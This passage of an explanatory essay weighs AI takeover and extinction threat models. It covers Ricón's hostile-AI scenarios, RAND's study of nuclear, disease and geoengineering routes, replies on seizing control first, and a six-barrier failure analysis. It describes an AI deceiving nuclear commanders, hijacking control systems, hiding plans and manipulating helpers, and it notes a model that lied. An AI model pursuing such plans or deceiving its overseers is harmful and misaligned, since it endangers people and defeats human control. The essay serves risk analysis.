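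That disagreement matters a great deal for predicting how often models will attack on their own. It matters less for Ricón's question, since Ricón assumes the hostile goal. The reasons Mythos 5 cited when it gave up in the simulated challenges are more relevant. Most were practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email address or open a GitHub account. Ordinary sign-up checks can therefore hold back an AI that has to deal with strangers, at least until it gets better at passing them.

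### Can one AI be good at everything it needs?

Deceiving a maintainer takes only a few skills. Conquering the world would take strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, research and the ability to run large organisations, all at once and against determined opposition. Critics of takeover stories argue that an AI would have to be close to the best in the world at all of these, and that nobody ever has been. Suppose that conquest takes six skills, and that the conqueror must be among the best one in 1,000 people at each. If the skills were unrelated, the chance that a given person had all six would be

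(1/1,000)^6 = 10^−18

There are about 8 × 10^9 people, so we would not expect to find even one. Talents tend to occur together, which makes the true chance higher, but such a person would still be extraordinarily rare.

The usual reply is that a general model's skills improve together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person who spends ten years on engineering has less time to learn persuasion. Companies will also want AIs that can run a business, which takes many of the skills on the list. Ricón adds that a general AI could use specialised programs for whatever it did badly.

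The critics answer that children also improve at almost everything between the ages of 10 and 20, yet still specialise as adults. More importantly, a hostile AI would have to outdo other AIs as well as people, and some of those AIs would be specialists working for its opponents. If everyone's AIs improve at the same rate, a hostile one never gets the lead it needs for conquest, however capable it becomes.

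So far the evidence is mixed. Models have improved at many skills together, but an earlier version of Mythos wrote exploits that few people could match, and Mythos 5 lied unconvincingly. Being bad at one skill can ruin a plan if it leads someone to discover the plan.

The objection has little bearing on whether such an AI could cause a catastrophe, because a destructive attack does not require the attacker to run a country afterwards. The people behind NotPetya needed an exploit, competent programming and a way into one company's accounting software.

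### Which scenarios could reach catastrophe

Attacks on connected computers are the most plausible way for a hostile AI to cause a catastrophe, because people have already done billions of dollars in damage that way. These attacks require no new weapon or willing accomplice, but they depend on somebody having failed to fix or disconnect vulnerable machines.

The scenarios that directly kill many people depend on weapons or equipment that already exist. The nuclear scenario requires nuclear weapons and a failure by the people who guard them. Malicious code in military equipment could kill on a large scale only if an army installed the equipment without finding the code. The drone attack could kill dozens of people and perhaps start a war, but the AI would need accomplices, and a human group with the same accomplices could do it too. The disease scenario depends on finding a skilled person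 who is willing to help or is deceived into helping. The robot factory matters to an AI that intends to manage without people, but it would not be a catastrophe in itself. It is also the least plausible scenario, because the AI would have to hide years of physical work.

In all of these cases, the AI does what a person could do from a computer, including hiring people. This supports the argument from the interface, but it also shows that the argument guarantees little, because the harm a person could do from a computer isn't limited to what happens on computers.

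Ricón concludes that, besides making AI safer, we should make society harder to attack, for example by securing the largest data centres and rehearsing AI attacks in detail. Ivan Vendrov, another reviewer, objected that this was like dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers, when it would be cheaper to fix the cars. Ricón agreed that a safe AI would be better than a fortified world, but replied that we may have little choice, because some people will build or use dangerous AIs on purpose.

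## Whether a computer-only AI could cause human extinction

The AI in Ricón's essay wants to make Earth uninhabitable. How hard that would be depends on physics and biology as well as planning. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work it out in their May 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the project team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis, which a single convincing counterexample would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

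To look for a way AI could cause human extinction, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND examined three dangers that many people already consider existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each, they worked out how much destruction it would take to kill everyone and what an AI would have to do to cause it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, calls these exercises simulations, but Vermeer describes them as an analysis.

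Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Vermeer's team doubted that such numbers were much use to policymakers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Physical quantities are easier to check. But because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that only might work does not refute it, so the team could find extinction possible and still keep the hypothesis.

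### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, or about 12,500 for each warhead, so to kill everyone on land, evenly spaced warheads would each have to kill everyone within about 63 kilometres. The blast of a typical warhead kills people only within several kilometres, so extinction would depend on radioactive fallout and on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

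Vermeer's team found that neither radiation nor ash from nuclear weapons would be enough to cause human extinction. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and even an AI that aimed them at the places with the most to burn could not produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

An AI would also have to get the warheads launched. The team considered three ways this could happen: a government could make AI part of its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could break into the control systems. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the team concluded that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that the situation could change if governments build AI into the decision chain or an AI gets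 into the systems without permission.

A later study seems to disagree about nuclear war. On 11 October 2026, a commission of 35 experts published a report in the medical journal *The Lancet* that ranked 17 threats to health. According to 字母榜, the commission put only famine after a nuclear war and malicious use of AI in its top category, which is for threats that could cause extinction before 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the commission as saying that "the likelihood of both dangers remains low".

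The commission's estimates are much lower than the losses from extinction would be. It estimated that nuclear conflict would kill about 133 million people by 2100 and cause the loss of 9.35 billion years of healthy life, and that malicious use of AI would cause the loss of 10.4 billion, roughly as many as obesity. If all eight billion people died and each lost 40 healthy years, the total would be 320 billion. The commission may have reduced its totals to reflect the low probability of the worst outcome, or it may have estimated the losses from a war that most people survive. Either way, the totals do not show that a famine could reach everyone. RAND addresses that question more directly.

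### Disease

The *Lancet* commission saw only one way for AI to cause extinction, which was by helping someone make a biological weapon. RAND's team also took disease more seriously than nuclear war. The number of survivors of a disease that reaches everyone is

survivors = 8 billion × (1 − share of people it kills)

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave 800,000 alive, with the food stored for eight billion. One that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

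The team thought an attacker could probably get close to 100% lethality, so the bigger obstacle is reaching everyone. Communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and many are already on islands or in remote places. The AI would have to find these people and kill them by other means, after most of the world's transport and electricity had stopped working.

The earlier steps also need people or very capable robots to do the physical work. In the laboratory trial, AI did not clearly help novices finish the work, and in RAND's scenario people oversee and carry out the attack. RAND's team could not determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

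That finding is weak, because almost nothing that depends on future technology can be ruled out. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, likewise says that extinction from any cause "cannot be ruled out". RAND's reasoning about isolated communities is more useful, because it identifies an obstacle to extinction that a deadlier disease would not overcome.

### Geoengineering

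The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year.

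The team came closest to refuting their hypothesis with this route. They called it "a true extinction threat" because nobody could escape the heat by hiding, but wrote that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

A few hundred megatons may be small for the world's industry but is enormous for a secret project. Moving 300 megatons would take 12 million lorryloads of 25 tonnes each, or about 23 years at one load a minute, day and night. The AI would have to buy the raw materials, run the factories and evade international monitoring for all that time, or run and hide many times as many factories.

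| Route | Physical limit | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 12,000 warheads, too few to reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Disease | Isolated communities; a few thousand survivors could be enough | Could not say whether it was a likely extinction risk, or rule it out |
| Geoengineering | A few hundred megatons of gases, made without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

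Vermeer concludes that extinction would be "immensely challenging" for an AI to cause but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods. A collapsed society would also be less able to survive the next natural disaster. The three routes could therefore be more dangerous together than the separate findings suggest.

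### What an AI would need

The team listed four things and concluded that an AI would need all of them to cause human extinction. Speed, knowledge and copies of itself would help the AI with some of these much more than with others.

The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, and speed, knowledge and many copies would not give it that aim. A person could order it to cause extinction, or training could produce the aim by mistake, which Vermeer considers plausible. The AI would not need to hate people. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories, and people die because they are in the way.

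The AI would also need control of physical systems that can kill people, such as launch systems or chemical plants. Its speed, knowledge and ability to run many copies would help, because much of this work is breaking into computers. An AI can look for flaws in thousands of control systems at once and learn from their manuals how each one works. But it can use the machines it hijacks only for what they are already able to do. In a chemical plant, it could misuse the materials on site, but people or other machines would have to order and unload more and replace worn valves.

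How much this limits an AI depends on how many capable robots people build and connect to the internet, because an AI could use them to act physically. Another paper from RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. It recommends preparing for this now, although it predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings and says that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

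The hardest requirement for the AI to meet is to keep running without people. Lee's point about repair crews is a much stronger objection to extinction than to catastrophe, because the AI has to keep running until it has killed the last isolated survivors, even if it doesn't need to keep running afterwards.

Having copies would help the AI a little as its hardware failed. If a tenth of the working chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years, and about an eighth after 20. With copies in many places, the AI could lose most of its hardware and keep running. But the chips need electricity. The team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down "almost certainly" once enough people had died, and if a power grid failed, every copy that relied on it would stop.

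An AI that knows how to repair an electrical transformer still needs people or robots to do the repair. Robots wear out too, so other robots would have to make their parts, mine the metals and run the chip factories. A thousand times more thinking would help to design this industry, but somebody would still have to build it. Until it was finished, an AI that meant to kill everyone would depend on people to keep it running.

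Geoengineering may not require an AI that can operate without human maintainers, because the gases would go on heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The AI would still need people to run the factories until it had made enough gas. The Sociable lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction as the requirements for this route, but doesn't mention operating without maintainers. That seems to conflict with the team's claim that an AI would need all four capabilities.

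Finally, the AI would have to persuade or deceive people into helping and keep its plan secret. It could talk to many people at once because it works fast and can run copies of itself, and its broad knowledge would help it invent believable reasons for its requests. But each extra helper raises the risk of exposure, as in Ricón's scenarios, and these plans could take years.

### Control before extinction

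The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that informs the public about such dangers, published a reply the following month, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND's team asked the wrong question, because an AI could take control of the world first instead of killing everyone directly. The AI could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

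Taking control requires much less killing than causing extinction. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, then surrendered, so by this count Germany had to kill only about 0.01% of the population. The reply also objects that a future AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND studied, and that the RAND team was trying to predict what something much smarter than themselves would do.

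An AI that ruled the world could openly order people to build factories, robots, power stations and chip plants for decades, until it no longer needed human workers. Most of the obstacles RAND describes depend on the assumption that the AI must act secretly or finish while society is collapsing around it, and neither would be true of an AI that was already in charge.

But when Germany bombed Rotterdam, its army had invaded four days earlier and was already in the city. Its threat to bomb other cities was believable because its aircraft could plainly do it. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could occupy their towns, arrest people and run the ports. A computer-only AI could threaten to destroy data or cut off electricity, and some governments might give in to a demand or two. Making them obey for years would be much harder, since the AI would have no soldiers unless it controlled an army's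 machines or persuaded people to fight for it.

The occupation also ended after five years, because Germany had not defeated all its enemies. Only an AI that controlled the whole world, including rival governments and their AIs, could take as long as it liked. The people it ruled would also have to keep obeying. The Dutch could expect most of their population to survive surrender, but people would be less willing to obey an AI if they learned that it meant to kill them.

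One commenter made a related complaint that the reply "moves the goalpost", because RAND's team had deliberately limited themselves to ways of killing everyone. Another asked for a concrete example of how an AI might do that. The Observatory answered that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as past genocides show, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable account of what an all-powerful ruler could do, but it doesn't explain how software would gain that power.

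The reply suggests that an AI might manipulate what people believe through news and social media so that they never resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it needs. Ricón's AI relies on much the same methods, which have the same weaknesses here. The Observatory admits that this is speculative and that calculations could not settle it.

An AI may be more likely to gain control because people hand control to it. If companies and armies came to rely on AI for most of their decisions, a hostile system would not have to conquer anything. In Cotra's scenario, this is how a hidden group inside one AI company comes to control governments. On this reply, the risk depends on how much authority people give AI and whether they could take it back, rather than on the warheads and gases RAND asked about. Speed and numbers matter mostly because they make AI useful enough that people want to delegate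 to it.

### Six barriers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) treats extinction and loss of control as separate outcomes and distinguishes three endpoints. In human extinction, everyone is dead. In irreversible collapse, some people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be alive and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

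They use failure-mode analysis, which means tracing how a harmful process could begin and spread, and asking at each stage what would have to fail for it to continue. They list six failures:

- developers fail to give the AI safe aims;
- tests fail to reveal the problem;
- containment fails to hold the AI;
- laws and institutions fail to restrain its use;
- people fail to intervene in time;
- humanity fails to preserve enough to survive or recover.

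If each barrier failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail together one time in a million. Sienicki and Sienicki do not make this calculation or give a probability of extinction. They warn that barriers can share weaknesses and that blocking one path may leave others open. Several barriers failed in the attack on Hugging Face without bringing humanity near extinction, because people could still shut the agents out and repair the systems.

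Sienicki and Sienicki agree with RAND's team that extinction needs a separate argument. People are spread across the world and live in different circumstances, so a war or an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Evidence for one step on a path to extinction does not prove the other steps, and neither does an AI's excellent score on a reasoning test. Their paper also distinguishes intelligence from resources and the ability to coordinate, which fits RAND's finding that an AI would need physical systems and willing or deceived helpers.

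RAND's team concluded that extinction by any of the three routes it studied would be implausible unless somebody was trying to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue, by contrast, that catastrophic risk requires neither hostility nor an explicit aim to harm people. Companies could race to deploy unsafe systems, several organisations could each assume that another was responsible for safety, or people could gradually come to depend on AI until they could not manage without it.

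Part of this disagreement comes from considering different outcomes, disempowerment and extinction. Gradual dependence on AI could plausibly lead to disempowerment without anyone wanting it to. It is much harder to see how dependence would kill the last isolated community, and Sienicki and Sienicki examine several pathways rather than "propose one detailed account of humanity's destruction". RAND's claim that somebody or something would have to pursue extinction for it to happen still looks stronger, at least for the three methods its team examined.

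Their distinction between disempowerment and extinction also shows that the Observatory's reply is missing a step. Losing control to an AI would lead to disempowerment, which would be terrible even if the AI never killed anyone. Extinction would also require the AI to have the goal of killing people, or at least a goal incompatible with their survival.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap,

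G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for people's ability to understand, restrain and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. But nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so nobody can calculate G, and a widening gap may still be safe if control began with a large margin. The formula is mainly a reminder that an estimate of how many copies could run is only half of what we need to know.

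### Catastrophe without extinction

Vermeer writes that "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough" for RAND's purposes. By that standard, a disease that killed 99.99% of people, almost eight billion, would not count as extinction. The team expected a nuclear war to be cataclysmic but not to cause extinction. Someone can therefore accept all of RAND's reasons for doubting extinction and still think that AI could cause the worst disaster in history.

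Most of those reasons apply only to killing the last survivors. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker needs access to something dangerous or valuable and enough time to damage it before anyone responds. The attacker does not have to find isolated communities, build robots to maintain power stations or hide a chemical industry for decades. The NotPetya attackers, for example, did not need the ability to survive without human maintainers, which they lacked.

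A thief or an AI that is careless about side effects could do billions of dollars in damage without wanting to harm humanity. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet by linking hijacked computers, according to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). He described damage in the billions of dollars, which would be a catastrophe but nowhere near extinction.

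In the same article, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismisses the extinction stories as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. He may be partly right, since the companies benefit from seeming to build something momentous. But the companies' interest in exaggerating the risk of extinction isn't evidence about whether an AI could wipe the computers of a few million businesses.

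The difference also affects what people should do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because that would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. The study instead recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and finds it irresponsible, partly because the full report treats deception of nuclear commanders and unauthorised access to nuclear systems as serious risks. The Observatory is right on that point whether or not AI could cause extinction, since a nuclear war that some people survive is still worth great effort to prevent.
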